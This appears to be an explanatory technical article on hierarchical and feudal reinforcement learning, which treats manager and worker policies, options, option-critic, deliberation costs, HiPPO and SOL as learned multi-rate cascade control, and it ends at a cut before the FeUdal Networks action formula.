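# Feudal and goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning as learned multi-rate control

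## A slow controller that sets targets for a fast one

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program makes decisions at more than one rate. In the common two-level form, an upper policy, the manager, picks a target every c time steps, where c is called the decision interval. A lower policy, the worker, takes that target as part of its input and picks an action at every step. The target, called a subgoal, can be a position to reach, a direction to move in, or a code that acquires a meaning during training. The manager learns from the extrinsic reward, which the environment gives for the task itself. The worker usually learns from an intrinsic reward, which it earns for meeting the subgoal, whether or not the task succeeds.

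People also make decisions on several timescales at once. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that we move our muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding what to have for lunch and what to do next in our careers. Engineers have long built machines in which a slow controller sets targets for a fast one, but they design both layers, whereas in hierarchical reinforcement learning both layers learn by trial and error.

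### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning covers methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes in detail the standard account, in which an agent interacts with an environment. The state describes the situation at a given moment. In a test problem where a pole is hinged on top of a cart on a short track, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. An action is what the agent can do at that moment, here a push on the cart. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step.

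The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, so it should not accept a small gain now that leads to a larger loss later. Most methods also discount future rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy.

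Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates a closely related quantity. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step the algorithm nudges its estimate toward what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, and the best estimate in the new state is 6. With γ = 0.99 the target is 6.94, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 5 to about 5.19. The agent does not need to know the environment's transition probabilities. *Q-Learning with Hidden-Unit Restarting*, a paper on the same balancing problem, credits Watkins with a proof that one form of the algorithm converges to the solution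 that dynamic programming would compute from those probabilities.

Each application of this update passes information back by only one step. If a reward arrives 400 steps after the decision that led to it, information about it has to pass back through 400 estimates, each of which may be wrong.

### Cascade control

Control engineers have a standard answer to a related difficulty. In a chemical reactor cooled by water in a surrounding jacket, a single controller could read the reactor's temperature and move the water valve. If the water supply turned warmer, that controller would not react until the reactor itself had heated up, which may take many minutes. Cascade control adds a second thermometer, in the jacket, and a second controller. The outer controller uses the difference between the reactor's actual and desired temperatures to calculate a target temperature for the jacket, called the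 setpoint. The inner controller moves the valve to hold the jacket at that setpoint. The textbook chapter *Enhanced Control Strategies* defines cascade control by this arrangement, in which the output of the primary (outer) controller is the setpoint of the secondary (inner) one.

Because of where it is taken, the second measurement shows an upset sooner than the final variable does, without any need to measure the disturbance itself, according to NPTEL's course notes *Other control strategies*. The inner loop can then cancel much of the upset before it goes any further. For this reason, Klaus Schmidt says in lecture notes for Çankaya University that the inner loop should be considerably faster than the outer one. Engineers call it multi-rate control when the loops run at different rates.

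Aircraft use a larger version, which is the opening example in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024). A guidance layer plans a route to the destination. It has to look far ahead, so it issues commands slowly. A control layer adjusts the steering surfaces and thrust to follow the route. It runs fast and uses simple rules because it must keep an unstable vehicle steady in real time. The guidance layer sends a reference trajectory down to the control layer, which sends the tracking error back up.

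For linear systems, *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slow layer, a planner, needs to know one number about the fast layer. This number, ε, bounds how far the real system can stray from the simplified model that the planner steers. The bound comes from a function that is always at least as large as the squared gap between the two systems, and that shrinks whenever it exceeds a fixed multiple of the squared size of the planner's command. If the two systems start together, the gap can therefore never exceed a constant times the largest command the planner may give. The planner then treats every constraint boundary as if it were ε closer.

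In Stamouli and colleagues' worked example, a robot moves through a maze whose narrowest corridor is 0.75 wide. The planner runs at 1 Hz. With the tracking controller at 2 Hz or faster, ε is at most 0.23, so moving both walls inward by ε leaves a usable strip of about 0.29 in the narrowest corridor. With the tracker also at 1 Hz, ε is 0.83, the strip vanishes, and the planner has no permissible path. They chose 2 Hz because, in this design, a faster tracker limited the planner to smaller commands. Their guarantee assumes linear dynamics without outside disturbances, and it ensures that the robot is inside the walls only at the planner's time steps, not between them.

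### When the inner loop is a learned policy

If a learned worker replaces the tracking controller, we lose the bound ε on tracking error, because the designer specifies a reward instead of a tracking law that could be analysed. The worker learns whatever behaviour training finds to earn that reward. If good tracking earns the most, the worker will probably track well in the states it visited often during training, but if some other behaviour earns more, it will do that instead.

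Jameson ran into both cases early, in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics* (1990), which used the cart and pole described above. The pole falls within a fraction of a second, so the controller has to push often. The cart drifts toward the end of its track much more slowly. The two motions are coupled, because holding the pole at a constant lean θ requires the cart to accelerate at g tan θ, or about 0.5 m/s² for a lean of three degrees. To move the cart back to the centre, the controller must therefore lean the pole in that direction and wait.

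Jameson first used a single learned controller for the whole task. It succeeded in 6 of 30 runs at 50 decisions a second, 15 of 30 at 25 a second, and 14 of 30 at 17 a second. Success improved at the slower rates even though a slower controller has more trouble balancing a pole. Jameson's explanation was that fewer steps separated a lean from its effect on the cart, so the network that predicts future reward did not have to look as many steps ahead.

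He then split the job between two controllers. The upper one learned from the external reward and set a desired pole angle once every 40 steps of the lower one. The lower one learned from the squared difference between that angle and the actual one. His paper prints this formula without a minus sign, but it must have worked as a penalty, since the lower controller learned to hold the commanded angle. At 50 steps a second, the hardest setting for the single controller, the two-level system succeeded in 9 of 10 runs. Decision intervals from 10 to 50 steps worked for most of his examples.

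The comparison somewhat favors the hierarchy, because Jameson knew that leaning the pole moves the cart and built that knowledge into the choice of command. He also trained the layers in phases. The lower controller practised on random commands, and he froze it before the upper one began to learn. Training times are hard to compare because the two-level system took about 300,000 steps in all, while he reports 360,000 for the single controller in his text and 110,000 in his table. I think the success rates are more trustworthy, though they also come from a small sample.

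In another experiment, Jameson dropped the tracking reward and gave the lower controller the same external reward as the upper one. Given enough time, the upper controller's commands stopped having any noticeable effect. Nothing in the lower controller's reward depended on them, so, as Jameson put it, they "became disturbances to be rejected". The lower controller had learned to counteract them as an inner loop would counteract gusts and bumps.

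He tried to fix this by forcing the lower controller to respond to the command. He kept the shared reward but added a term to the lower controller's training that made its prediction of future reward depend on the command, without specifying what the command should mean. The lower controller then responded reliably and kept the pole up. A new command usually made the pole jump to a different angle and then drift back. In several runs, the lower controller learned the original scheme without being trained to, holding the pole at an angle proportional to the command. But the upper controller solved the whole task in only 5 of 15 runs. In many of the failures, the lower controller's responses had covered too little of the state space for the upper controller to steer the system.

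Later researchers learned of Jameson's work mostly through *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, in which Dayan and Hinton proposed having managers reward workers for obeying them. They date his work to 1992 and compare its slow commands to reference trajectories, which a lower agent learned to follow from the squared trajectory error. They add that both his tracking system and his forced-response system learned very effectively to balance the pole. That is fair for the pole alone, but Jameson's own counts show a large difference between the two systems on the full task, which includes the cart.

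### What a decision interval costs and buys

Suppose the manager decides every 10 worker steps, so c = 10. Something unexpected happens just after a decision. The manager cannot respond for 10 steps, and if surprises arrive at random moments the average wait is about 5. The worker, which receives the state at every step, can respond at once, but only within its current subgoal. A robot heading for a point down the corridor can correct for a shove straight away. If a door closes in front of it, the subgoal itself is now wrong, and the worker will go on pressing toward a point behind the door until the manager's next turn. (Some designs, options among them, let an event end the command early.)

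In return, fewer decisions separate the manager from a distant reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the discount over ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The manager's learning target is the sum of the rewards during the interval, each discounted by the number of steps since the interval began, plus 0.904 times the value of the best subgoal ten steps later. The table shows this calculation for a reward 400 steps away.

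| Decision interval c | Longest wait (steps) | Average wait (steps) | Discount per decision | Decisions until the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0.99 | 400 |
| 10 | 10 | about 5 | 0.904 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | about 20 | 0.669 | 10 |

The reward 400 steps away has a weight of about 0.018 in every row, because 0.904^40 ≈ 0.99^400, so the fourth column doesn't mean that the manager discounts the future more heavily. The manager has to get a chain of 40 estimates right, whereas a flat learner has to get 400 right. Jameson saw the same effect when he slowed down his single controller.

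A designer could instead keep a discount factor of 0.99 per manager decision. At c = 10, the same reward would then have a weight of about 0.67, and the manager's horizon would be roughly ten times longer. The designer may want this, but it changes the objective, and a manager and a worker that discount time differently can rank the same behaviors differently even if they receive the same rewards.

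According to Klissarov and colleagues, making fewer decisions also helps with exploration and planning. An agent that commits to a course of action for a while explores further than one that chooses afresh at every step, and a planner that predicts in long jumps applies its model fewer times, so less error builds up. The drawback is that a fixed set of longer behaviours may be unable to express the best policy, which primitive actions always can. Their example is a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves a great deal of learning but doesn't work on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

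### Influence, compliance and intent preservation

Jameson's experiments show that "the worker follows the manager" can mean several things, which an example may help to distinguish. A café owner tells the assistant on the late shift to have the counter clear by six. She wants this because the morning staff need to start work as soon as they arrive.

A subgoal influences the worker if changing the subgoal changes what the worker does. Compliance means that the worker brings about the state the subgoal names. Suppose an assistant is told to clear a counter by six. He hurries, carries half the cups to the kitchen and gets stuck washing them, so the counter is still covered at six. The instruction influenced him, because he would have spent the evening differently without it, but he did not comply with it.

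Suppose that at one minute to six he sweeps everything into a cupboard. The counter is clear, as instructed, but the morning staff spend their first twenty minutes looking for the milk jugs. This is a failure of intent preservation, which requires the worker's behaviour to serve the purpose of the subgoal as well as meet it. He would have fully satisfied the owner if he had washed the cups and put them where the morning staff look for them.

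An assistant can also comply without any influence from the owner, for example by clearing the counter every night out of habit. Another assistant might disobey her and still give her what she wanted, by leaving the counter full of cups and jugs laid out for breakfast.

In these terms, Jameson's lower controller lost influence when it shared the manager's reward. With the forced response, it had influence but nothing definite to comply with. With the tracking reward, it complied, and the purpose was preserved because Jameson had chosen the lean of the pole as the command, which is physically tied to the cart's position. In most tasks, nobody can specify such a link in advance, so the manager has to find useful subgoals itself. The intrinsic reward measures only compliance, so a worker gets the same reward for the cupboard as for the clean cups, regardless of which one helps with the task.

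If a subgoal keeps leading to poor extrinsic reward, its estimated value falls and the manager picks it less often. This correction helps only if another subgoal makes the worker do better, and it comes at the manager's slow rate, after the worker has already performed poorly.

Two questions apply to any hierarchy of this kind: whether the slow manager's subgoals constrain the fast worker's actions, and whether the worker still serves the manager's objective when it maximises its own reward. An experimenter can test the first by holding the state fixed, changing the subgoal, and checking whether the actions change and achieve the new subgoal. Testing the second requires comparing the worker's intrinsic reward with the task reward, because a worker can collect all of its intrinsic reward while the hierarchy performs badly on the task.

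## Options: when control returns to the slow layer

A fixed decision interval ends on schedule, even if a door has closed in front of the robot in the meantime. The alternative is to let the state determine when the manager gets its next turn. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave this idea the form that researchers still use, the options framework. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. In a semi-MDP, a decision can last for a varying number of steps.)

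### The parts of an option

An option has an initiation set, an internal policy and a termination function. The initiation set contains the states in which the manager may choose the option. The internal policy picks actions while the option runs. The termination function, β, gives the probability that the option ends on arrival in each state.

One of Sutton and colleagues' examples is a robot that has to dock with its battery charger. The initiation set could be the states in which the charger is in sight, and the policy steers the robot onto it. The termination probability β equals 1 when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight. If something knocks the robot off course and it loses sight of the charger, the option ends and the manager chooses again.

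An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step. Options can also have time-outs. A termination rule based only on the current state can't account for elapsed steps, so Sutton and colleagues let termination depend on the whole history since the option began. A fixed decision interval is then a special case in which every option ends at exactly its c-th step.

In the options framework, the manager is the policy that picks options, and the worker is the internal policy of the running option. The manager's command is the name of an option. The definition of an option doesn't include a target state or a reward of its own, so "compliance" is meaningful only if the designer adds one or the other.

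### Decisions of varying length

In call-and-return execution, the manager picks an option, the worker follows it until β ends it, and the manager picks again. For the best policy that uses a given set of options, the value of choosing option o in state s satisfies this Bellman equation:

Q(s, o) = E[ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, s′ is the state in which it ends, and r is the discounted sum of the rewards received during those steps. The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. When k is fixed, the whole expression is the learning target for a manager that decides every k steps.

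When k varies, the average E has to be taken over the product of the discount and the value that follows. Suppose that half the time an option ends after 4 steps in a state worth 10, and otherwise after 20 steps in a state worth 2. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted value is about 5.62. Multiplying the average discount by the average value gives about 5.34, which is too low because the option reaches the more valuable state sooner.

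Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. With single-step moves alone, each sweep of value updates over the grid spreads correct values outward from the goal by one cell. With the hallway options, and the goal in a hallway, two sweeps gave accurate values for every state. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, so the planner also needed the single-step moves.

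### Cutting an option short

Under call-and-return, the manager can't switch options until the current one ends, even if a better one becomes available. Interruption lets it switch early. At every step, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing the current option, with V(s), the value of letting the manager choose again, and ends the option if V(s) is higher.

Sutton and colleagues prove that adding this rule to a policy over options never lowers its value in any state, and raises it wherever an interruption has some chance of happening. The proof first considers an agent that can interrupt only its first option, does so wherever switching is worth more, and then follows the original policy. Each interruption replaces a lower value with a higher one, so the agent does at least as well. Repeating the argument for every later option gives the theorem. The theorem assumes exact values,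 though, and an error in a learned estimate can make the agent end an option that was worth keeping.

In one of their examples, an agent crosses a plane using seven controllers, each steering straight to its own landmark. Running every controller to completion takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts the corners and needs 474, while the best possible path takes 425. In another example, a mass must move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one controller that stops it at 1 and another that stops it at 2. If the agent runs the first to completion, the mass brakes almost to a standstill halfway and the trip takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 if the agent switches early. In cascade control terms, interruption means that the outer loop sends a new setpoint before the inner loop has settled on the old one.

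The agent has to make this comparison at every step, which call-and-return avoids. Sutton and colleagues argue that the check takes far less computation than the planning that produced the values. In the extreme case, the agent could switch to the best option at every step, so no option would run for more than one step. The long options would still have been useful for speeding up the earlier calculation of the values.

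### Option-critic

The options in these examples came with hand-written policies and stopping rules. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn both from the task reward, together with the manager's choice among options. The designer specifies only how many options there should be. Their method assumes that every option is available in every state, which removes the initiation set. (Klissarov and colleagues list later work that learns initiation sets and work that extends the method to more than two levels.)

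The basic algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The manager picks an option o, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.
2. The option's internal policy picks an action, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
3. The critic, the part of the program that estimates values, moves its estimate for that action toward r + γU, where U = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′). If β is 0.2 in s′, continuing is worth 0.95 and choosing afresh is worth 1.00, then U is 0.96.
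4. The internal policy becomes more likely to pick actions with high estimated values.
5. The termination function changes according to the difference between Q(s′, o) and V(s′).
6. The option ends with probability β. If it ends, the manager picks again, and otherwise the same option continues.

Step 4 trains the worker on the task reward. Subgoal methods such as FeUdal Networks give the worker an explicit goal and reward it for pursuing that goal. Bacon and colleagues object that training an option on its own reward ignores how changing the option affects the overall objective. Their worker has no separate reward to exploit, but it also has no subgoal to follow, so the manager influences it only to the extent that training happens to make the options differ.

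Step 5 follows from the formula for U, which we can rewrite as Q − β(Q − V). Raising β slightly therefore changes U by −(Q − V) for each unit of increase. Bacon and colleagues call A = Q − V the advantage of the current option. Their termination gradient theorem adds up this effect over everything that follows:

gradient of the return = − Σ μ(s′, o) · (gradient of β in s′) · A(s′, o)

The weight μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ with option o running, with later arrivals discounted. The update raises the probability of ending the option in s′ when the advantage is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive. This is a gradual version of interruption, which ends the option as soon as the advantage turns negative.

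Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in a four-room grid, moving the goal after 1,000 episodes and averaging the results over 350 runs. Option-critic recovered faster than two flat learners. Its options were also more likely to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as useful places to stop. With eight options, it outscored the original deep Q-learning network, a flat learner, in three of four Atari games. In a run of Seaquest with two options, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

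### Why options shrink

In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues noticed that options tended to get shorter during training. If the manager always picks the highest-value option, V(s) is the maximum of Q(s, o) over all options, including the current one. The current option's advantage, Q(s, o) − V(s), is therefore negative when another option is better and zero when the current one is best, so the termination update can raise β but never lower it.

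This is strictly true only for a greedy manager. If the manager picks at random 5% of the time, V becomes an average that includes those picks. With two options worth 1.00 and 0.95, V is 0.99875. The better option then has an advantage of +0.00125, which lengthens it slightly, while the other has an advantage of −0.04875, which pushes 39 times as strongly toward shortening it. Estimation errors add to the problem. When eight options are worth nearly the same, the highest of the eight estimates is usually too high, so the current option will often look worse than the alternative even when it isn't.

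In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) plotted the average termination probability during training on four Atari games. Without any countermeasure, it quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. The training objective does not prevent this, as *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also points out. Single-step actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally, so training options purely for return does not favor longer ones.

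For control, this collapse turns the slow layer into a fast one. The manager now decides at every step, as if c were 1, and its command commits the worker to nothing beyond the next action. Changing the option may still change that action, so influence can survive, but the agent has lost the persistence that helps it explore. (Option-critic never had the shorter chain of value estimates that a fixed interval gives the manager, because its critic passes rewards back one step per update however long the options are.)

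### A price for switching

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update. Harb and colleagues explained this margin as a deliberation cost, written η, a penalty applied each time an option ends. They took the idea from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which treats thinking as a use of limited resources. In their model, choosing an option uses a lot of these resources, while carrying it out uses almost none.

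A longer option spreads the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ). With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, that is about 9.2 steps, so a cost of 0.10 comes to roughly 0.011 per step, compared with 0.10 per step for an option that ends after every step.

The termination update adds the cost η to the advantage. The table shows the effect of η = 0.10 when choosing afresh is worth 1.00.

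| Value of continuing | Advantage | Effect on β with no cost | Advantage plus 0.10 | Effect on β with the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | none | +0.10 | falls |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | rises | +0.05 | falls |
| 0.85 | −0.15 | rises | −0.05 | rises |

In the second row, the cost makes the option tend to continue rather than end, even though another option is worth 0.05 more. The manager gives up that 0.05 to stay with the option longer. In the third row, the gap in value is larger than the cost, so the option still tends to end.

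Harb and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one counts only the immediate cost of a switch, as in the table, while the other also includes the cost of future switches in the value estimates. With the simpler version, η = 0.01 and η = 0.02 both beat the cost-free agent in all four games. In Hero the score rose from 2,625 to about 20,000, while in Breakout it rose only from 395 to 421 and 430.

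Counting future switches gave much more erratic scores. In Asterix, the agent scored 700 at η = 0.010, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.030, so the best of these scores could be misleading. Harb and colleagues built their agent on A3C, a flat method whose published scores of 28,766 in Hero and 552 in Breakout were higher than those of any of their option agents. They warn, however, that A3C started its test games differently.

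The clearest evidence comes from Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without a cost, the agent switched options at every step. With a cost, it kept the same option along whole stretches of path and ended it only at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

The program saved little computation by doing this. At every step, its neural network computes features that the internal policies, termination functions and option values all share, so choosing another option adds almost no computation. In these experiments, the deliberation cost acts mainly as a preference for longer options. Its size also has to suit the task. A cost of 0.10 matters when values are near 1 but hardly at all when they are near 100, and Harb and colleagues found that the same cost reduced termination by different amounts in different games.

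Earlier work suggested treating the cost as a missed opportunity. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned cost that depends on the state and the current option. The designer no longer has to set the penalty by hand, but the signal that trains the cost now strongly affects how long options last.

### When one option does everything

If the cost η is too high, options stop ending. For example, if η is 0.70 and no option's value ever exceeds the current one's by more than 0.60, the advantage plus the cost is positive in every state, so training pushes β toward 0 everywhere. The manager then picks an option at the start of the episode, and the worker follows it to the end.

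The worker may still do the task well. Each option's internal policy receives the full state and trains on the task reward, so a single option can learn the whole solution if its network is large enough. One option can also take over without a high cost. If it gets ahead early, a greedy manager picks it more often, so it receives more training and its lead grows. Eventually, the manager may pick the same option every time, and then it makes no difference how often the option ends.

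Here the manager has no choice left to make, whereas Jameson's manager lost its influence because the worker learned to counteract its commands. In control terms, the outer loop sends one setpoint at the start and never corrects it, so any feedback on the slow timescale has to happen inside the worker. The return alone will not reveal either collapse, because both leave a flat policy that may score well. Detecting them requires checking how long options last and how often the manager changes its choice. Harb and colleagues' largest deliberation cost was 0.03, and the options they show from Amidar still ended at intersections, so the collapse to a single choice is a prediction from the formula for higher deliberation costs.

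### Random commitments

*Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems with termination by not learning it. In its method, HiPPO, the manager picks one of six sub-policies, or skills, and runs it for a random number of steps drawn in advance, between 5 and 15 in the experiments. Both layers receive the number of steps remaining as an input, and both train on the task reward. HiPPO is named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far a policy can change in one update.

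Unlike a random commitment length, a learned stopping rule can react to a closing door. If commitment lengths are drawn uniformly from 5 to 15 steps, the manager waits at most 15 steps after a surprise and about 5.5 on average. That average is slightly longer than with a fixed interval of 10, because a surprise is more likely to fall inside a long commitment than a short one. Li and colleagues accept that their scheme can express fewer behaviours than options can, but argue that the restriction helps training. A skill that ends at unpredictable times also has to work from a wider range of starting points.

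Li and colleagues tested HiPPO on simulated robots that had to jump over walls or collect apples while avoiding bombs. It learned faster than flat PPO and reached a better final performance. HiPPO performed poorly when the manager chose at every step. Flat PPO that repeated each action for several steps also did worse than HiPPO, so persistence alone did not explain the gain. They report that option-critic failed to learn these tasks, and suspect that its options explored less persistently and differed too little from one another.

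The case for random over fixed commitments is weaker. With the robots unchanged, random commitments scored 5.11 against 4.38 for a fixed interval of 10 with a snake-like robot, but 3.22 against 3.84 with a four-legged one. Li and colleagues then changed the robots' mass, joint damping, inertia or friction without further training, and the random version lost a smaller share of its score in 6 of the 8 comparisons. However, each of the three methods in their table has the same snake score for changed damping as for changed friction, which suggests either a copying error or two changes with the same effect. Counting those two comparisons as one would leave 5 of 7, from five training runs per method.

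HiPPO also gives some evidence that the manager's choice of skill affects how the worker acts. The worker's actions had an average probability of 0.31 to 0.44 under the skill the manager had selected, while the highest probability under any other skill was about 0.1. Li and colleagues measured this at the tenth training iteration, so the skills may have become more alike later.

### When the manager also chooses the length

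*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scalable Option Learning (SOL), in which the manager picks both an option and the number of steps to run it. The number comes from a list that doubles each time (2, 4, 8 and so on), and the option runs for exactly that long. Control engineers call this self-triggered control because the controller sets its own next decision time. An option that ends when the robot loses sight of its charger is closer to event-triggered control.

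SOL trains the manager on the task reward and, unlike option-critic and HiPPO, trains each option on its own reward, which the designer usually supplies. When the manager switches options, the old option stops receiving its reward, so the algorithm adds an estimate of what that option would have earned by continuing. The worker therefore learns to pursue each option's reward as if the manager would never interrupt it.

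Henaff and colleagues say that their options did not collapse to the shortest length. Their explanation is that if the best plan is to run an option for 8 steps, the manager gets essentially the same reward by choosing it once for 8 steps, twice for 4 or four times for 2, so a bonus for varied choices spreads its picks across these lengths. This argument covers only cases where reconsidering early brings no benefit. In other cases, the manager still has a reason to choose short lengths. The options also could not have collapsed to single steps, because the shortest length available was 2.

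Their other contribution is speed. In a batch of parallel games, different policies with different rewards are active at once, which makes the computation hard to run in parallel. SOL uses a single network for the manager and all the options, with an extra input that marks which of them is active. On the dungeon game NetHack it processed 43,000 steps a second, compared with 50,000 for a flat agent, 1,200 for the fastest earlier hierarchical method they tested and 75 for option-critic. They trained SOL for 30 billion steps in about two weeks, which would take more than twelve years at option-critic's speed.

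The NetHack agent had two options, one rewarded for gains in score and the other for gains in health, and the manager's reward was the score. SOL ended training ahead of a flat agent trained on the score alone and another trained on a tuned mixture of score and health. Since the second flat agent was also rewarded for health, the health reward alone does not explain SOL's advantage. Henaff and colleagues also built a version of HiPPO on the same fast system and trained it with the task reward only. It did no better than the flat agents, so the layered structure was not enough by itself either. SOL was still improving when training stopped. These results come from five runs per method.

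They also designed some smaller tests to be hard for flat agents. In one, the player can collect gold or leave by a staircase for a single large reward, and the best plan is to gather gold until the last possible step. SOL came close to the best score of 28, while the other agents got stuck at between 20 and 23. In a G-shaped maze where the agent must first move away from the goal, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did. On the standard mazes, however, flat agents solved every layout once they had enough training, so the advantage may be limited to tasks with this kind of trap. (Whether hierarchy itself deserves the credit for such gains needs more controlled experiments.)

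In two of the smaller tests, Henaff and colleagues also replaced the hand-written option rewards with learned ones. A second network learned to predict from the state which option was running. One option received the task reward, and the others received reward for being easy to identify. The agent learned more slowly but reached a similar final score, so SOL does not always need a designer who knows which behaviours will be useful.

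The health option shows why it helps for the manager to decide how long the worker runs. Henaff and colleagues think the mixed reward did not help the flat agent because a reward for health discourages fighting and exploring, which reduce health but raise the score. In a smaller game with a horde of zombies, the player must retreat to a temple and heal for dozens of steps without earning anything. A worker rewarded only for health would probably never leave the temple. The manager can use that worker without adopting its objective because it can end the healing and call the fighting option, provided it has learned when the player has healed enough.

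## Feudal learning: rewarding the worker for meeting the manager's goal

In SOL, the designer usually writes the reward that each option earns, whereas in feudal reinforcement learning the designer supplies only the possible orders. The manager picks an order, and the worker earns reward for carrying it out. Dayan and Hinton named the scheme after the feudal fiefdom, where each lord had complete power over the people below him and answered to a lord above. Their system can have many layers, and each middle layer is the worker for the layer above and the manager of the layer below.

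### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards its worker for meeting the subgoal it was given, whether or not this helps the manager meet its own goal. A worker that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if it happens to bring about what the manager needed. Cascade control divides responsibility in the same way, so the outer controller is responsible for a badly chosen setpoint.

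Rewarding the worker for meeting the manager's goal helps most early in training. The worker can practise meeting goals before the manager has learned which goals are useful, so the lower layers can become skilled even if the system has never reached its final goal.

Information hiding limits what each layer observes. A manager observes the state only in the detail needed to choose between its orders. A worker does not observe the order its manager was given, and the layer above the manager does not observe how the manager divided up the task. The manager needs only a signal that its order is complete and the total penalty incurred in completing it. The upper layers therefore have far fewer states to learn about.

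### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a grid maze where the agent has to find a goal at an unknown location. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for each block. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring block, or a search for the goal inside the current block. The top layer can only order a search, and the bottom layer can only move. A manager chooses again when the agent crosses into another of its blocks, so its decisions last a varying number of steps, as options do.

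When such a hierarchy produces a bad outcome, the learning algorithm has to determine which layer was responsible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the manager may have chosen a poor goal, or the worker may have failed to carry out a good one. Dayan and Hinton update a manager's estimates only when every layer below did as ordered, so that managers learn only from the "honest labour" of those layers.

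If a manager orders a move south and the worker moves east into the wrong block, the manager learns nothing from the attempt, so the worker's mistakes don't lower the manager's estimate of a good order. The drawback is that this estimate reflects what happens when the worker obeys, but depends little on how often it does. An order that succeeds once in a hundred attempts could look as good as one that always succeeds.

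Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary one-step Q-learning in a 32 × 32 maze, measuring the average number of steps to the goal over all possible test locations. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many low-level actions on moves that didn't carry out the higher-level order, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. After a while it learned much faster than Q-learning. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, because a high-level manager can send the agent straight to another part of the maze when it predicts that the goal is there.

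They then moved the goal and saw a similar pattern. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but it had already learned how to get around the maze and could explore the rest efficiently. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system overtook the flat one after fewer iterations when the task was more complex. They warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters, so better tuning of either system could change the size of the advantage and perhaps the point where the curves cross.

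Dayan and Hinton acknowledge several drawbacks of the scheme. A worker has to learn to carry out every possible order, including those that are useless for the current task. In the 32 × 32 maze, a flat learner needs 4 values for each of 1,024 squares, or 4,096 in total. The lowest feudal layer needs 4 values for each square under each of five possible orders, or 20,480. With one fixed goal, much of this learning is wasted. For example, the feudal system learned to travel east between two quarters of the maze, although that trip was not on the way to the goal. They therefore expect the method to be more useful where tasks change.

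Feudal learning also needs a sensible division of the state space. Even in the small example maze, the block boundaries made the agent go north from a square where going south was better. Hiding information can also be inefficient, since a worker with access to the order its manager received could sometimes take a shortcut. But if every layer had access to all the information, each would face a problem as large as the original.

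A more serious problem, according to Dayan and Hinton, is that the manager's coarse view may leave out details that determine what happens next. For instance, if a wall runs through a block, the agent may be able to leave eastward from the northern half but not from the southern half, and a manager that sees only the block can't tell which half the agent is in. They say this can make a task insoluble.

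### Directions as goals

In a maze, the manager can use blocks of the maze as goals, but a video game doesn't come with such a map. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) has the manager learn the space in which it sets goals. At each step t, a network turns the screen into features, which the manager converts into a latent state sₜ, a list of numbers that acquires its meaning during training. The manager also outputs a goal gₜ, a unit vector in the same space.

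The goal is a direction in which the latent state should move. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to target states because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many situations, such as one that might mean going up for air in a submarine game, wherever the submarine is.

The worker adds up the manager's most recent goals, over a window of c steps, and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix φ to get a list of 16 numbers, w. From the screen and its own memory, it also computes a matrix U with one row for each action. The action probabilities are then:

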